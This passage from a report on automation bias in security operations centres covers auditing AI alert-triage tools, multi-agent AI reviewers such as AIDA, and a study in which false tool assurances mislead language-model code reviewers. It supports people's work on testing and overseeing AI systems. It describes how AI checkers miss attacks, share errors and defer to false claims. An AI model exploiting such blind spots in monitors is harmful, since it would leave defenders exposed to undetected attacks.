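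(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01.

Even after a clean audit, the miss rate could therefore be as high as 1%, or 100 missed attacks among the 10,000 closures. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

An upper bound of 1% is almost no reassurance when attacks are rare. In Yang and colleagues' centre, one alert in 10,000 came from a successful attack. A tool that closed every alert there, including all the attacks, would pass a 300-alert audit about 97% of the time.

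| Missed attacks among 10,000 closures | Chance that 300 random checks include at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

At five minutes each, 300 checks take 25 hours and 2,600 take more than 200. A centre can spread the work over several months, but the checks then measure the tool's average performance over a period in which the tool, the network and the attackers may all have changed.

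These calculations also assume that auditors recognise every attack they see. If they missed 46%, as analysts in Bono's trial did when shown a wrong "harmless" verdict, a clean sample of 300 would be compatible with about 185 missed attacks instead of 100. At the 17% miss rate of analysts who saw no verdict, the figure would be about 120. Auditors should therefore not see the verdict, and the centre should mix known attacks into the sample to measure how many the auditors catch.

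Targeted samples find more misses for the same effort. A centre might concentrate on closures that involve administrators' accounts, unfamiliar programs or searches that returned nothing. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 closures fit that description and contain eight of the ten missed attacks. Checking 300 of the 500 would uncover about five attacks on average, while 300 random checks would uncover 0.3. But the targeted sample gives no information about the other 9,500 closures, so the centre still needs some random checks to find unexpected kinds of mistake.

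*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) builds such checks into an AI triage system. A language model writes triage rules from 100 past alerts, and the system may use only rules that miss none of the real threats in those alerts. A single missed threat in a later sample of closed alerts triggers a rewrite of the rules based on recent data.

Chen and colleagues tested the rules on later alerts from a large company's SOC. The rules missed no threats in three of the four types of alert, but missed about 19% in the fourth, which concerned programs running on the company's computers. The system had adjusted its rules until they caught all 40 threats among the past alerts of that type. Even in a fresh sample, catching 40 out of 40 would be compatible with a miss rate of 7%.

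The experiment did not test the sampled checks. Its labels came from analysts' everyday decisions, so a threat they had wrongly dismissed would count as harmless.

### A second AI as checker

A second AI could review every closure, which no team of auditors has time to do. In the simplest version, a model reconsiders its own verdict, but this introduced more errors than it fixed in the tests reported in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. When the model criticised and revised its verdicts, it corrected 16 wrong ones and made 79 right ones wrong. When it wrote and answered questions to check its verdicts, it corrected 25 and made 132 right ones wrong.

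The first method increased the number of false alarms from 8 to 65, while the second cut the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67 out of 225. Most of the first method's changes came without new records, so the model was usually reinterpreting evidence it already had.

The same study's improved system, AIDA, missed 3.1% of attacks, compared with 40.4% for the best of five simpler methods. It splits the work between separate AI agents. An investigator searches the logs and reaches a verdict, citing the records that support it. A critic sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning, and argues against the verdict. A judge then decides, and can close the alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the search was thorough enough.

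The separate review does not explain the fall in missed attacks. The judge overturned 31 of the investigator's 1,247 verdicts, all on false alarms, so it caught no attacks that the investigator had dismissed. Tests on a smaller set of 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks, support this. The counts below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

| Who takes part | Attacks caught (of 54) | False alarms |
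|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | 50 | 5 |
| Investigator and critic, with the critic deciding | 51 | 9 |
| Investigator and judge | 52 | 4 |
| All three | 50 | 1 |

The investigator alone caught as many attacks as the full system. The investigator's instructions require it to cite evidence and to treat an empty search as a gap, which may explain much of the improvement, but the researchers did not test those instructions separately. The review seems useful mainly for removing false alarms, though there were too few errors to be sure even of that. In this test, the full system processed more than five times as much text per alert as the investigator alone.

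A reviewer that sees only the investigator's evidence will miss whatever the investigator missed. In a second simulated network, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. It missed the other because the investigator's search was too narrow and returned only the original alert. The critic and the judge both agreed with the investigator's wrong conclusion.

Different procedures can also share errors. The five simpler methods all used the same model, and all five missed the same 26 attacks. Their individual miss rates imply that this number would have been only about nine if their errors had been independent. A second AI is therefore likely to add more protection if it runs on a different model and does its own searches.

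AIDA also wrongly escalated about 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, a centre with 100,000 alerts a day would have about 1,200 false escalations a day. Checking all 100,000 with the model the researchers used would cost about $11,000 a day, at about 11 cents per alert.

### AI checkers that trust other tools

An AI reviewer may also be misled by another tool's mistakes. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models notes from a code-analysis tool and asked them to look for security flaws in program code. Some notes falsely stated that the code contained a necessary safety check, and others that a check was missing. The study used 916 pairs of functions, each consisting of a flawed version and a repaired one.

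False assurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models' answers contradicted them far more often. A false alarm seems to prompt the model to search for the check reported missing, which it then finds, whereas an assurance prompts no such search.

Similarly, wrong "harmless" verdicts misled analysts in Bono's trial much more clearly than wrong "malicious" ones. If models behave the same way in alert triage, an AI reviewer's approval could add little protection to an analyst's, because both could accept a message that antivirus software has removed a threat, as a hospital's security supplier did before the attack on Ireland's health service.

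Telling the models to treat assurances as unproven did not reliably help. The most promising instruction worked in the first set of tests but failed in a repeat. Checking each claim against the code in a separate request, then showing the model which claims were false, worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but a second model's gain was about half as large and not significant.

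The equivalent in a SOC would be to search the computer for the malicious files before telling the reviewer that they are gone. Liu and Gao tested code review, where the model already had the evidence, so deference could be worse in triage, where the model has to fetch the records first.

### Fewer alerts, rotation and training

All these checks are easier when fewer alerts arrive. The best experimental evidence for reducing alerts at source comes from Rosso and colleagues, who found that students were more likely to report a quiet attack when fewer irrelevant rules were active. However, a working centre can't know which rules will be irrelevant to the next attack.

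A few sources often produce much of the noise, as penetration tests and faulty logging software did in Yang and colleagues' centre. Repairing the software would remove its share of the noise without hiding any attacks. During a penetration test, the centre could suppress alerts from the testers' addresses using a rule that expires when the test ends, since such exceptions tend to accumulate.

Switching off a rule is riskier. In the four days of records used to test AIDA, one rule that fires on successful logins to a mail server produced 433 of the 1,247 alerts, all harmless. Without it, the queue would have been 35% shorter. But an intruder who uses the clerk's stolen password also produces a successful login. It would be safer to keep recording such logins and raise an alert only when one follows a suspicious pattern, as the password-spraying rule does.

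The evidence for rotating analysts between duties is indirect. In the Cloud Security Alliance's study, for example, second investigations were less complete, but tiredness may not have been the cause. Rotation also has a drawback if it moves analysts away from networks they know, since Ben-Asher and Gonzalez found that knowledge of a particular network improved decisions. A centre could test rotation by giving the same analysts drills early and late in a shift, with and without a change of duties in between.

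The evidence on training is more direct but mixed. Teaching people about automation bias did not reduce omission errors in the experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, so a lecture about it is unlikely to help analysts notice attacks labelled as harmless by the tool. Practice on real attacks looks more promising, since it improved detection in Dutt and colleagues' experiment. Analysts could practise on attacks wrongly labelled harmless and have to name the record that contradicts the label, but this still needs to be tested.

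### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. Hunter and colleagues cite the 2021 draft of the article as a legal reason to run reliance drills, but the final text does not require drills, audits or proof that people catch the system's errors.

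Article 14 does not apply to most alert triage tools because it covers only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists safety components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, but recital 55, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A tool with another purpose could still be covered. For example, software that scores employees' behaviour to find insider threats might count as worker monitoring, which Annex III also lists, if the employer uses the scores to evaluate staff.

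The Act originally required these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for Annex III systems until December 2027 at the latest. Whichever date applies, the duties do not cover a tool used only for cybersecurity, so a centre that wants protection against automation bias with such a tool has to write it into its own procedures or its contract with the vendor.
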